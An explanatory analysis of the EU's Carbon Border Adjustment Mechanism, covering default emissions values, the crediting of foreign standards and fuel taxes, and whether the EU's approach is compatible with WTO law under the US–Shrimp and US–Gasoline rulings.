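Importers can avoid the default by getting verified data, but that takes time and money. According to National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), a verifier must generally visit the plant in the first year and at least once every two years after that. Verifiers may be based outside the EU, but they need accreditation from a recognised body. The Climate Leadership Council, an American policy group, complains in *Getting CBAM's Emissions Measurement and Verification Right* that a producer also needs a full year of verified data before it can use its own figures. The group thinks this makes the option theoretical for now and penalises the cleaner producers that CBAM should reward. The Commission expected verifiers to be scarce in 2026, which was one of its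 reasons for phasing in the mark-ups.

The cost of verification is largely fixed, so small exporters pay more per tonne. Neder estimates that for Chinese flat steel, default values may be cheaper than actual data for a firm exporting less than 550 tonnes (about twenty lorryloads) to the EU in 2026, or less than 350 tonnes in 2034. Most steel by weight probably comes from exporters above these limits, so default values should become a smaller problem as verifiers catch up with demand.

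Verified emissions data are harder to get for products made in several stages. A factory that makes steel tubes may buy its steel from a mill that has never sold to Europe and has no reason to pay a verifier. The rules let the factory combine actual data for its own process with default values for the steel. But most of the emissions come from making the steel, and if those are counted at default values, a standard that made the mill cleaner would hardly affect the bill for the tubes. Neder advises Chinese manufacturers to buy from suppliers that export to the EU, since those suppliers have a reason to collect the data.

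In December 2025 the Commission proposed a power to require default values where it has good evidence of a high risk of abuse, unless the importer provides better documentation. This could penalise an honest plant in a sector with many cheats, because the plant might have trouble getting credit for its reductions.

### Electricity

Importers of cement and fertilisers pay for direct emissions and for emissions from the electricity used in production, while importers of iron and steel, aluminium and hydrogen pay only for direct emissions. These rules still applied in November 2026, when Neder modelled wider coverage of electricity emissions as a possible change.

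Canada's limit on emissions from coal-fired power stations can therefore reduce the bill for Canadian cement, but not for Canadian steel or aluminium. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, and generating that much from coal releases more than 12 tonnes of CO2. At 75 euros a tonne, a charge on those emissions would exceed 900 euros. If a government forced its power stations to eliminate them, and this raised the price of electricity by 5 euros per megawatt-hour, the smelter would pay 70 euros more per tonne of aluminium and its CBAM bill would stay the same.

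Even a smelter running on coal power pays no border charge for its electricity emissions, so the regulated smelter is not paying twice either. Its complaint is that CBAM gives it no advantage over a much dirtier rival.

Leaving out electricity emissions benefits some steelmakers. Suppose a standard leads a mill to replace its blast furnace with an electric one, so that direct emissions fall from 2.0 to 0.3 tonnes per tonne of steel while electricity emissions rise by 0.4. Total emissions fall by 1.3 tonnes, but the importer pays for 1.7 tonnes less. The 0.4-tonne difference saves the importer 30 euros per tonne of steel.

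Where electricity does count, the default value takes years to fully reflect a cleaner power grid. The Commission averages the grid's emissions over the latest five years with reliable data, so that a drought or other unusual event in one year doesn't change the figure too much. If new regulation halved a grid's emissions from 0.8 to 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour in one year, the five-year average would at first fall only to 0.72. For cement, which takes about 0.1 megawatt-hours per tonne, the gap between 0.72 and 0.4 adds only 2.40 euros per tonne to the charge, but it would add more for a product that uses more electricity.

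### Costs that have not yet reduced emissions

Stern and Lankes write in the LSE report that a product's carbon content reflects the effect of past policies on current emissions. A mill preparing for a standard that takes effect in 2030 may spend heavily on a new furnace from 2027, but for those three years its steel will still carry 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. A carbon tax paid in the same years would be deductible from the border charge from the start.

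The delay doesn't necessarily put the mill at a disadvantage against European producers. An EU mill building a cleaner furnace also pays for its emissions until the furnace is running, although the foreign mill may have had less choice about when to invest.

Regulation can impose costs on a company without reducing the emissions embedded in its products. If a government orders a steel company to close its oldest blast furnace, the company loses the furnace's remaining value and national emissions fall. But steel from the company's other plant has the same embedded emissions as before, so its importers pay the same charge. The closed furnace makes no steel on which to claim a saving. This is a gap in Boute's argument, because closing the dirtiest plants is one of the main ways a technology ban reduces emissions.

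### Selling the cleanest goods to Europe

Measured emissions can also lower the bill where there has been no regulation. A company or country with both clean and dirty plants can send its clean output to the EU and sell the rest elsewhere, a practice Mehling and Ritz call resource shuffling. They count it among the risks of using actual emissions, but still prefer actual emissions to default values.

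Neder estimates the charge on China's CBAM goods, of which it exported 11.2 million tonnes to the EU in 2025. If those goods had China's average emissions, the charge would be 1,385 million euros a year once fully phased in, in 2034. If China sent its lowest-carbon goods instead, the charge would be 303 million, or 78% less. Neder also expects European prices to rise as free allocation ends, which would bring exporters more revenue. Counting that revenue, Chinese exporters would bear a net cost of 935 million euros with average goods but gain 147 million with the lowest-carbon ones.

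These are modelled figures, and buyers' specifications and long-term contracts would probably prevent a perfect reallocation. But China exports so little of its steel to the EU that a few clean plants could supply it. Neder calculates that one new plant in Zhanjiang, built to run on hydrogen and able to make a million tonnes of iron, could supply almost all of China's steel exports to the EU if the steelmaker mixed in 50% scrap.

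Suppose one country's standard has cut emissions at all its steel plants to 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, at a cost of 30 euros per tonne of steel. Another country has no standard, and half its steel comes from plants that emit 1.4 tonnes and half from plants that emit 2.6. If the second country exports only from its cleaner plants, importers pay 105 euros per tonne on steel from either country. The EU has recognised the emissions of the steel it buys, which may have little to do with the exporting country's climate policy. CBAM gives a government no incentive to regulate its dirtier plants if those plants don't sell to Europe.

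*Industrial decarbonization in a fragmented world*, a paper from the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, proposes that the EU use standardised emission values instead of each producer's own until global carbon pricing has progressed further. Exporters would then gain nothing by choosing which plant supplies Europe, but a regulated plant's emissions cut would also no longer lower its charge. With a standardised value of 2.0 tonnes, the plant in the 50-euro case would bear costs of 180 euros under its government's standard and 150 euros without it.

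## Why the EU does not convert foreign regulation into a carbon price

The EU could credit foreign standards more directly by estimating each standard's carbon-price equivalent, the carbon price that matches it in cost or in effect. Importers would then deduct that amount as if the producer had paid it. The European Commission decided against this in 2021, when it designed CBAM.

### The Commission's reasons

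The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021), which accompanied the CBAM proposal, deals with foreign regulation in one sentence. The Commission acknowledged that countries also cut emissions through regulation, but it cited "conceptual difficulties" in deciding when a non-price measure is equivalent to a carbon price. It also noted that most countries, like the EU, use both kinds of measure.

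The Commission didn't explain why it matters that countries use both carbon prices and regulation. It probably meant that a fair comparison would have to include the EU's own regulation. European steelmakers must also comply with rules on pollution and energy efficiency, and they get no discount on their allowances for the cost. If the EU credited a Korean mill for such costs, the mill would get a discount that no European mill gets, unless officials first worked out and subtracted the cost of EU regulation.

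The decision also follows from the purpose of the charge. The Commission wanted imports to bear the carbon price they would have borne under the EU ETS if made in the EU. It listed similar carbon pricing for imports and domestic goods among CBAM's specific objectives, but classed pressure on other governments to adopt stricter climate policies as only an "ancillary" effect. A scheme to reward climate effort in general would need a different formula.

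*Delivering Climate Mitigation under Diverse National Policy Approaches*, a 2022 IMF and OECD report to the G7, gives an economic argument for the EU's choice. It compares two firms with the same costs of cutting emissions, one under a carbon price and the other under a regulation that requires the same cut. Both pay for the cut, but only the firm under the carbon price also pays for its remaining emissions. If the EU exempted the regulated plant in the 50-euro steel example from the border charge, the plant would have an advantage of 105 euros per tonne of steel over an equally clean EU producer.

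The IMF and OECD add that regulation abroad weakens the environmental case for a border charge, because it limits carbon leakage. If an order moves from a European mill to a foreign one that must also keep to 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, the steel is no dirtier than before. Total emissions can still rise, because the European mill no longer needs its allowances, and another EU plant can buy them and emit the 1.4 tonnes instead. The foreign mill emits another 1.4 tonnes, which its standard allows because it limits emissions per tonne of steel, not total emissions. The EU withdraws some surplus allowances from the market, which reduces this effect but probably doesn't eliminate it.

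### How to estimate a carbon-price equivalent

Economists begin with a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the policy, and then try to separate the policy's effect from everything else that changed. To express the result in euros per tonne, they can look for the uniform carbon price that would have produced the same cut in emissions, or divide the policy's cost by the tonnes it avoided. The IMF and OECD call the first figure a carbon price equivalent and the second an effective carbon price.

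Nobody can observe the baseline. The owner of the steel plant might have replaced an old furnace anyway and cut emissions from 2.0 tonnes of CO2 to 1.8. The standard would then have removed 0.4 tonnes rather than 0.6. The IMF and OECD recommend using several baselines, with different assumptions about factors such as fuel prices, and reporting a range. That is good practice for research, but a customs bill has to be a single amount.

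Isolating the policy's effect requires a model, or the judgement of someone who knows the industry. Consultants who studied Estonia for a 2013 OECD report assumed that new renewable electricity replaced power from oil shale, a very dirty fuel. Those who studied Chile assumed that it replaced an average mix of fossil fuels. Each assumption may suit its country, but the difference makes the results harder to compare. People also change their behaviour in response to rules. For example, a fuel-efficiency standard makes driving cheaper, so some owners drive more and cancel part of the saving.

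The uniform price depends heavily on whether it applies to the whole economy or just the regulated sector. Suppose steel accounts for 5% of a country's emissions and the standard cuts steel emissions by 30%, which lowers national emissions by 1.5%. The IMF and OECD cite an estimate that raising carbon prices by 10 euros per tonne cuts CO2 from fossil fuels by 3.7% on average, so an economy-wide price of about 4 euros would have the same effect as the standard. A price on steel alone would have to match what the cut costs the steelmakers, which was 50 or 120 euros in the examples. A government seeking credit would prefer the steel figure, which is more relevant to a charge on steel but is a poor measure of how much the country is doing for the climate.

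### What economists have measured so far

The Australian Productivity Commission's *Emission reduction policies and carbon prices in key economies* (2011) was an early attempt at such comparisons. It identified more than 1,000 carbon policies in nine countries and analysed the major ones in electricity generation and road transport. The cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions varied widely, even within a country. Emissions trading was relatively cheap, while support for biofuels and small-scale renewable power achieved little at a much higher cost. The Commission concluded that the policies "cannot be expressed as an equivalent single price". In 2013 the OECD extended the study to more countries and to cement, paper and household energy, and again found large differences in cost within and between countries.

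The International Monetary Fund has gone further in converting policies into prices. *A framework for comparing climate mitigation policies across countries* (2022) sets out its method, and the report to the G7 contains results for the 19 countries in the G20. IMF staff used a model of energy use to estimate how much each country's policies and targets would reduce emissions by 2030, then calculated the economy-wide carbon price that would achieve the same reduction. This price was above 100 dollars per tonne of CO2 in six countries, between 20 and 50 dollars in seven, and below 20 dollars in the other six.

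These figures include regulation, but largely in the form of targets. The staff found it impractical to separate the effects of overlapping policies, so they assumed that countries would meet their targets and estimated the effect of doing so. Saudi Arabia had almost no renewable electricity in 2021 and was aiming for 50% by 2030. The model's carbon-price equivalent for this target was 86 dollars per tonne, the highest for any renewables target in the group. If the EU had credited that figure in 2022, it would have reduced its charge for a target that Saudi Arabia had not yet met. The model also had few policy inputs for the industries that CBAM covers, because the staff found few concrete policies for industry apart from carbon prices and fuel taxes. Only eight of the countries had industrial targets for emissions or energy use.

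The OECD's effective carbon rate, another well-known measure, leaves out regulation. It is the sum of carbon taxes, emissions-trading prices and fuel excise taxes per tonne of CO2. According to the OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates in 2023* (2025), a carbon tax or trading system covered almost 27% of emissions in 79 countries, and fuel excise taxes covered 24%. Some emissions fell under both, so 44% had a positive rate, but only about 11% had one of 60 euros or more.

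The other measure is the total carbon price, which Agnolucci, Fischer and colleagues developed for the World Bank in *Measuring Total Carbon Pricing* (2023). It includes carbon taxes, emissions trading and fuel taxes, as well as fuel subsidies and special VAT rates, which can make the total negative. They found that indirect prices still make up most of the global total. Boute reports that they excluded regulation on principle because they thought expressing it as a price would misrepresent the incentives it creates.

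Even for carbon pricing, the EU could not simply copy the OECD's rates into its border charge (CBAM). Those rates include the market price of an allowance even if a plant got its allowances for free, whereas CBAM credits only what the plant paid.

Since 2022, governments have worked on comparing climate policies through the OECD's Inclusive Forum on Carbon Mitigation Approaches, which has more than 60 members. *Options for assessing and comparing climate change mitigation policies across countries* (Pisu, D'Arcangelo and colleagues, 2023) laid some of the groundwork. It recommended estimating the effects of policies with detailed models of each sector, then feeding the results into a model of the whole economy to avoid double counting.

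The forum released its first policy database in December 2025. It covers about 1,600 policies, including performance standards, and has validated data for 38 countries so far, according to the OECD's *New climate policy database maps mitigation policies across 60 countries* (2025). The governments concerned checked the entries. But the database only describes policies and does not put a price on them. The OECD also tells users of its *Climate policy dashboard* not to treat the number of policies as a ranking.

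*What makes climate change mitigation policies work?*, which the forum published in May 2026, combines 336 estimates from 121 studies and finds that regulations and economic instruments reduce emissions by comparable amounts. But measurable features of a country, such as its income or the rule of law, explained little of the variation in results. The analysis points instead to unobserved factors, such as enforcement and administrative capacity. An official in Brussels could therefore read a foreign standard closely and still not know how much it had reduced emissions.

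The forum has also started to study how one country's climate policies affect others. *Better understanding the cross-border spillover effects of climate change mitigation* (Dellink, 2026) summarises a framework that the forum published in January. Existing research is fragmented and concentrates on Europe, particularly the EU ETS. Estimates will probably improve, but the forum is less likely to ever produce official carbon-price equivalents, because it decides by consensus and its members would know that a low figure could cost their exporters money.

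### Four figures for one steel plant

Even with perfect data, officials would have to decide which figure to credit. In the 120-euro version of the steel example, the regulated plant spends 72 euros on the cut and its total cost is 177 euros, compared with 150 for the EU producer.

A uniform carbon price would have to reach 120 euros per tonne to produce the same cut, because at any lower price the plant would rather pay than make it. Dividing the cost by the tonnes avoided also gives 120. Spreading the 72 euros over the 1.4 tonnes the plant still emits gives about 51 euros per tonne. The plant pays nothing for those 1.4 tonnes at home, so the figure under CBAM's present rule is 0. The table shows the effect of letting the importer deduct each figure for every remaining tonne of CO2. The last two columns are in euros per tonne of steel.

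| Basis for the credit | Credit per remaining tonne of CO2 (euros) | EU bill | Exporter's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on remaining emissions | 0 | 105 | 177 |
| Amount that matches the EU producer's cost | 19 | 78 | 150 |
| Compliance cost spread over remaining emissions | 51 | 33 | 105 |
| Uniform price with the same effect | 120 | 0 | 72 |

A credit of 120 euros would more than cancel the bill, leaving the exporter with costs of 72 euros against the EU producer's 150. The credit is meant to remove a disadvantage of 27 euros, but it would create an advantage of 78. With a credit of 51 euros, the EU would refund the whole cost of compliance, and the exporter would still be 45 euros better off than the EU producer. A credit of 27 euros per tonne of steel, or about 19 euros per remaining tonne of CO2, would make their costs equal, but none of the standard methods produces that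 figure.

For a standard that removes *a* tonnes at *k* euros each and leaves *r* tonnes, the equalising credit per remaining tonne is:

a × (k − P) / r

P is again the certificate price. If *k* is below P, the plant needs no credit. Only the part of the cost above the EU carbon price counts, and officials can't calculate that part from an average.

The earlier plant reached 1.4 tonnes in six steps, which cost from 10 to 120 euros per tonne of CO2. A uniform price would have to reach 120 euros to bring about the last step, so this plant has the same carbon-price equivalent as the plant in the table. But only two of its steps cost more than 75 euros, and together they leave it 5 euros per tonne of steel worse off than the EU producer. A credit of about 3.60 euros per remaining tonne of CO2 would make up the difference. The plant in the table needs more than five times that credit, although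 both plants obey the same standard and make the same cut. To set the credits correctly, the EU would have to know what each step cost each plant.

The credit would also change with the price of EU allowances. For the plant in the table, it would fall from 19 euros to 13 if the certificate price rose from 75 euros to 90, and would disappear if the price reached 120. If the owner would have cut emissions to 1.8 tonnes without the standard, and the EU producer had done the same, the credit would be 13 euros even at the current price.

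Another problem with the equalising credit is that it rises with a regulation's cost rather than with the emissions it cuts. A government that cut 0.6 tonnes at 50 euros per tonne would earn its exporters no credit, while one that spent 200 euros per tonne on the same cut would earn them 75 euros per tonne of steel. Some expensive rules are worthwhile because they bring a new technology into use and others are badly designed, but officials could not tell which were which from the cost alone.

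### Overlapping policies, other aims and inflated costs

Real plants are usually subject to several policies at once. Suppose the plant that can avoid CO2 for 50 euros a tonne faces both the standard and a domestic carbon tax of 60 euros. If the government abolished the tax, the standard would still force the plant down to 1.4 tonnes. If it abolished the standard, the tax would still make the cut worthwhile. Each policy's effect is therefore zero when measured against today's policies, but the full 0.6 tonnes when measured against no policy at all.

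Analysts have to settle such cases by convention. In the IMF's results for Germany, the renewable electricity target has a carbon-price equivalent of 53 dollars, and adding the phase-out of coal power raises it to 93. The IMF staff attribute the extra 40 dollars to the phase-out because they added it second. They say that the split is ambiguous and that readers should look at the combined figure. But a combined national figure is of little use for a border charge on steel, since it also covers things like electric cars and home insulation.

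A cap on total emissions can cancel the emissions cuts from another policy. The IMF and OECD give the example of a ban on inefficient light bulbs in a country with a fixed cap on emissions from power stations. The ban saves electricity but frees allowances for other plants to use, so total emissions stay the same. A calculation based on the electricity saved would credit the country for a reduction that did not happen.

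Deciding which rules count as climate policy is also hard. Stern and Lankes, whose report for the G7 defended the use of measured emissions, pointed out that many rules with other aims, such as limits on local air pollution, also reduce greenhouse gases. Suppose the 72-euro investment in the steel plant also removed soot that was making its neighbours ill. If officials attributed half the cost to cleaner air, the other half would come to 60 euros per tonne of CO2 avoided, which is below the certificate price. The equalising credit would then fall from 27 euros per tonne of steel to nothing, even though there is no obviously correct way to divide the cost.

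A credit based on a plant's own costs would also give the plant a reason to exaggerate them. If the plant with costs of 50 euros per tonne of emissions avoided persuaded officials that it had spent 120, it would gain 27 euros per tonne of steel, or 2.7 million euros a year on exports of 100,000 tonnes. Its government would have little reason to object, because the EU would bear the loss. A carbon tax is easier to check because an overstated payment won't match the treasury's record of what it received.

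Even honest estimates of compliance costs can be wrong. Boute cites research on environmental regulation that found important discrepancies between regulators' cost estimates and what companies later spent, and a shortage of data on the costs of pollution-control technology. Trade officials already examine foreign companies' accounts in anti-dumping cases, so auditing compliance costs may be possible. But a steelmaker's accounts show what it paid for a new furnace, not what it would have spent without the standard, and the credit depends on the difference.

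### Fuel taxes and fossil fuel subsidies

Most of these problems don't arise with indirect carbon prices, such as fuel taxes. Officials can convert a fuel tax into a carbon price by dividing it by the CO2 that the fuel releases, as in the earlier diesel example, without a baseline or an estimate of the plant's costs. Plants also pay a fuel tax on the emissions that remain, so the economic argument against crediting standards does not apply to it. The Commission's argument about conceptual difficulties does not apply either, because it concerned non-price measures.

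Boute defends the EU's refusal to convert standards into a carbon price, but still wants it to credit fuel taxes, which the OECD and the World Bank already measure. Similarly, *Designing Effective Border Carbon Adjustment Mechanisms* (Dominioni and Esty, 2023) describes an "effective" border adjustment that would credit importers for explicit carbon prices and for those implicit in measures such as fuel taxes. According to Boute, Dominioni and Esty consider non-price policies hard to value but see no insurmountable obstacle to counting effective carbon prices, since governments have long experience of assessing foreign subsidies in trade cases.

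Their proposal would matter most to developing countries, which often have no carbon tax and lack the institutions to run emissions trading but do tax fuel. Agnolucci and colleagues found that many of them, especially those that import most of their fuel, contribute substantially to global carbon pricing once indirect prices count. The EU would have to subtract the indirect carbon prices its own producers pay. If a foreign plant pays fuel taxes worth 20 euros per tonne of CO2 and its European competitors pay 5, the fair credit is 15 euros per tonne, which reduces the bill on 1.4 tonnes by 21 euros.

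By the same logic, fossil fuel subsidies should count against a country. Suppose a plant pays a carbon tax of 10 euros per tonne of CO2, but its government keeps gas so cheap that the plant saves 15 euros per tonne of CO2. On balance, the government is encouraging the plant to emit. Under CBAM the importer can probably still deduct the tax, because compensation only counts if it reduced the carbon price itself, as Boute points out. Cheap gas for everyone does not change the carbon tax. If officials subtracted the subsidy from the tax, the importer would have nothing to deduct.

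The IMF and OECD give several arguments against counting existing fuel taxes. Governments mostly introduced these taxes to raise revenue or to deal with problems such as traffic and local air pollution, and did not set the rates in proportion to carbon. The taxes have also already had their effect on emissions, so leaving them unchanged won't produce further cuts. These are good reasons not to count an old petrol tax towards a country's 2030 climate target. They are weaker reasons to ignore it at the border, where the aim is to equalise what producers pay. The EU deducts old carbon taxes there, even though they have also already had their effect on emissions.

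A better objection is that the national figures mostly reflect taxes that heavy industry doesn't pay. According to the IMF and OECD, fuel taxes net of subsidies in the G20 countries in 2020 averaged 193 dollars per tonne of CO2 on petrol and 105 on diesel, but only 9 on coal burnt in industry. The net tax on industrial coal was 4 dollars in both China and India. A steel plant in either country that emitted 2 tonnes of CO2 from coal per tonne of steel would have paid about 8 dollars in fuel tax on that steel, and the EU would still have to subtract what European plants pay. If officials used a national average instead, they would credit steelmakers for taxes that motorists pay.

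Counting subsidies could make a much larger difference, to exporters' disadvantage. In the same data, the net tax on natural gas in industry is minus 99 dollars per tonne of CO2 in India, minus 68 in Saudi Arabia and minus 33 in Russia. Makers of nitrogen fertiliser use a lot of gas, so some of them would lose any deduction they had for a carbon price. Governments that want the EU to recognise fuel taxes may be less keen for it to count subsidies too.

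They would also dispute the numbers. As Boute explains, the IMF measures a fuel subsidy against the supply cost, which includes the price the fuel would fetch abroad if the country could export it. A government can therefore count as subsidising gas even if it sells the gas at home for more than it costs to produce and pays no money to anyone. Economists have good reason to define subsidies this way, because the country can't sell the gas it burns at home at the higher export price. A gas exporter might reply that cheap energy is a natural advantage, like the rivers that supply Norway's hydropower.

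The Commission would also have to decide which EU fuel tax to subtract from the foreign one. In the IMF and OECD data, the net tax on industrial gas in 2020 was 111 dollars per tonne of CO2 in France and minus 18 in Germany. If the Commission subtracted the French figure, hardly any foreign fuel tax would earn a credit. If it subtracted the German one, a country with no fuel tax would appear to deserve a credit. An EU average would be workable, but it would not match the tax that producers face in either country. This choice is no harder than others the Commission has made for CBAM, such as setting default emissions for whole countries. Difficulty of measurement is therefore a much weaker excuse for ignoring fuel taxes than for ignoring standards, whether or not trade law obliges the EU to use existing methods.

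## Whether trade law allows the refusal

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules do not mention carbon charges at the border, so a government that objects to CBAM has to rely mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on trade in goods. A WTO panel hearing the complaint would first decide whether CBAM breaches GATT's rules against discrimination. If it does, the panel would then decide whether the exceptions in Article XX excuse the breach.

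### Most-favoured-nation and national treatment

Article I of GATT, the most-favoured-nation rule, requires a WTO member that gives an advantage to one country's product to give it unconditionally to like products from every other member. Panels decide whether products are alike by comparing their physical properties, uses, customs classification and appeal to consumers. By most of these measures, steel that emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne produced is like steel that emits 1.4. The EU could argue that buyers now care about the difference, but many buyers care only about price.

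CBAM's exemption for countries that take part in the EU ETS or have linked their own systems to it, such as Norway and Switzerland, is an obvious target for a trade-law challenge. Boute reports that Venzke and Vidigal (2022), in *Are Trade Measures to Tackle the Climate Crisis the End of Differentiated Responsibilities?*, see the exemption as an advantage that like products from other countries do not get. Marín Durán is more cautious, because any country could in theory link its system to the EU's. She thinks the exemption might still breach Article I if its conditions put other countries' goods at a disadvantage in practice.

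The default values also differ by country. Suppose the default for steel is 2.0 tonnes of CO2 for one country and 2.6 for another. Once free allocation has ended, an importer without verified data would pay 45 euros more for a tonne of steel from the second country, even if the two mills were identical. The EU would answer that the importer could have used verified data.

Article III, the national treatment rule, forbids members to tax imports more heavily than like domestic products or to regulate them less favourably. Venzke and Vidigal think a panel might find the deduction discriminatory because it applies only if the producing country has a system of monetary payments, which excludes regulation that involves no payment. Espa and Holzer also rely on national treatment when they object that regulated producers may bear carbon costs twice.

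The double-cost argument is weakened because a panel judges how the importing country treats the goods. In the 120-euro version of the steel example, the regulated plant ends up 27 euros per tonne worse off than its EU competitor because its own government ordered an expensive emissions cut. The EU charges both plants the same 75 euros for each tonne of CO2 they emit.

Other features of CBAM do favour EU plants. For each tonne of steel it makes in 2026, a European mill that emits 1.2 tonnes of CO2 against a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes can sell its spare allowances for about 12 euros. An equally clean foreign mill gets nothing, because the border charge cannot fall below zero. A complainant could base a national treatment claim on this difference without mentioning foreign regulation.

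The EU also has to keep CBAM from counting as a customs duty. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, explains that Article II of GATT bars members from charging duties above their notified rates. The EU's notified rate for most steel is zero, so if a panel classed CBAM as a duty rather than an internal charge, almost any CBAM payment on steel would breach Article II.

Boute concludes from the legal literature that CBAM probably breaches the non-discrimination rules and will need an exception. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* finds the charge compatible with WTO law overall.

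### The environmental exceptions

Article XX(b) allows measures that are necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Article XX(g) allows measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, as long as the government also restricts production or consumption at home. Boute thinks the EU could fit CBAM under either paragraph without much difficulty. Paragraph (g) is probably easier, because the EU would not have to prove that the charge is necessary, and the EU ETS already restricts emissions at home.

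In its WTO complaint, Russia accused the EU of using CBAM to restrict trade "under the pretext of climate policy", as quoted in S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025). The EU does have a commercial motive, since CBAM protects European steelmakers from competitors that pay less for carbon. But carbon leakage harms the climate as well as European industry, so a panel would find it hard to treat the environmental aim as a pretext.

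The opening clause of Article XX is harder to satisfy. It bars a government from applying a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail", or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. The United States failed this test in two cases that trade lawyers now apply to CBAM.

### The American turtle rule

Sea turtles can drown when they get caught in shrimp trawlers' nets. In the late 1980s the United States began requiring its own trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, grids that guide turtles out of the net through an escape hatch. In 1989 Congress banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm turtles, unless the US government certified the exporting country. Officials at first applied the ban only to countries in the wider Caribbean, but in 1995 a US court ordered them to extend it worldwide. By 1996, most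 countries with turtles in their shrimping grounds could get certified only by requiring the same devices.

India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO in US–Shrimp. GATT generally prohibits import bans, so the outcome depended on Article XX's exceptions. In October 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, accepted that sea turtles were an exhaustible natural resource and that the ban related to conserving them. But it ruled that the United States had applied the ban in an arbitrary and unjustifiable way. The United States had required other countries to adopt "essentially the same" programme as its own without considering whether their conditions were different. It had also turned away shrimp caught with approved devices if they came from an uncertified country.

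The Appellate Body also criticised how the United States had treated the four complainants. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort in Asia. It had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the complainants about four months. US officials refused certification without holding a hearing or giving written reasons.

The United States kept the ban but revised its guidelines in 1999. A country could now get certified by showing that its own programme protected turtles about as well as the American one, with or without the devices. Officials also agreed to admit individual shipments of turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries, and American diplomats began negotiating with governments around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States could not impose such a ban without an international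 agreement.

In October 2001 the Appellate Body rejected Malaysia's complaint. It ruled that the United States could require exporting countries to have a programme "comparable in effectiveness" to its own, which left them enough flexibility, but could not require essentially the same programme. The United States had to negotiate seriously and in good faith, but did not have to reach an agreement. Because the test of comparable effectiveness looks at results, governments could also use it in other fields, such as AI safety.

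### The American gasoline rule

In US–Gasoline, decided by the Appellate Body in 1996, the United States argued that treating foreign refiners equally was too difficult. A clean-air rule required refiners to keep their gasoline at least as clean as in 1990. American refiners could prove their 1990 quality from their own records, but most foreign refiners had to use a fixed baseline, roughly the American average. A Venezuelan refiner whose gasoline had been dirtier than average therefore had to improve it, while an American refiner with identical gasoline did not.

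Venezuela and Brazil complained. The United States replied that its officials could not reliably check foreign refiners' records or trace each shipment to its refinery. The Appellate Body accepted that the rule related to conserving clean air but rejected this excuse. As Boute recounts, it pointed out that governments already had "established techniques" for such work and used them in other areas of trade. It also faulted the United States for not seeking help from the Venezuelan and Brazilian governments, and for considering what a fixed baseline would cost American refiners but not foreign ones. The United States then changed the rule to let foreign refiners use their own baselines.

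CBAM's default values resemble the fixed baseline in the American gasoline rule, but importers can avoid them by paying for verified data. Most foreign refiners did not have that option. The EU would come closer to the American rule if it adopted the Commission's 2025 proposal to require default values where it sees a high risk of abuse. The EU would then need good evidence that verification could not deal with the abuse.

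### Whether the deduction is too rigid

The critics rely mainly on US–Shrimp. Marín Durán thinks the exemption for linked trading systems could look like the EU using its market power to make other countries adopt its own carbon pricing. Espa and Holzer expect governments to accuse the EU of arbitrariness if it ignores every measure other than a carbon tax or emissions trading. Venzke and Vidigal find it hard to reconcile the EU's insistence on carbon pricing with Article XX.

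CBAM lacks some of the worst features of the original turtle rule. Importers with verified data pay a smaller charge on cleaner steel from any country, and no government needs certification before its mills can sell to Europe. Boute therefore argues that critics should not judge CBAM by the deduction alone. Measured emissions already reflect standards and technology bans, so the EU is not requiring other countries to copy the EU ETS.

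Espa and Holzer, and also Marín Durán, remain concerned about the refusal because measured emissions do not reflect the full cost of complying with a foreign climate policy. Their concern matters only if the foreign policy has to match the EU's in cost. If it has to cut emissions as effectively as the EU's, CBAM already gives a standard credit for every tonne the policy avoids. The turtle case supports the EU, since the Appellate Body compared how well programmes protected turtles, not what they cost fishermen.

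But if only emissions matter, as this defence claims, the EU's deduction of a carbon tax from the charge is hard to justify, because a plant can pay the tax without cutting its emissions. The Appellate Body ruled in a 2007 case about Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres that the reason for any discrimination must be connected to the aim that justifies the measure.

The EU's best answer is that the deduction also serves to prevent leakage. A plant that pays the full EU carbon price at home has no carbon-cost advantage in Europe, so charging it again wouldn't help. But a plant that only has to meet an emissions standard pays nothing for its remaining emissions, so without the border charge it could undercut an equally clean EU producer.

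A complainant could reply that replacing European steel with equally clean foreign steel doesn't harm the climate, but other plants could then use the European mill's allowances to cover their own emissions. A panel could find the EU's distinction between taxes and standards justifiable even if it thought a broader credit would be fairer.

Boute uses US–Gasoline to defend the EU's decision not to credit compliance costs. The American excuse failed in that case because established techniques were available. Boute argues that the EU's position is different because governments have no established technique for converting a performance standard into a carbon price and do not routinely do so. He cites researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, who found no accepted method for turning a mix of incentives and standards into a carbon cost.

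This is a good defence for now, but it would weaken if the OECD's climate forum or anyone else developed an accepted method. A complainant might also suggest something simpler, such as letting exporters apply for a credit if they can prove that a standard cost them more than the EU carbon price. The revised turtle rule similarly left it to exporting countries to show that their programmes worked. But officials could check those programmes by looking at fishing practices and turtle deaths, whereas to check a steelmaker's claim they would have to know what it would have spent without the standard.

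The EU should also be able to show that it tried to cooperate with other governments, because the United States lost both cases partly for not doing so. The CBAM regulation allows the EU to negotiate agreements with other countries on how it takes their carbon prices into account. If it negotiated only with countries that price carbon, a country that relies on standards instead could compare itself to the Asian shrimp exporters.

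### Fuel taxes

The same reasoning makes it harder for the EU to justify ignoring fuel taxes. The OECD and the World Bank already convert them into carbon prices, so the EU could not easily claim that no conversion technique exists. Boute thinks a panel is more likely to find discrimination in the treatment of fuel taxes than in the treatment of standards. *Methods of Crediting Carbon Prices under the CBAM* (Marcu and colleagues, 2023) defends the EU's approach and would credit only pricing measures that behave like the EU ETS. Boute thinks this would be too rigid under US–Shrimp.

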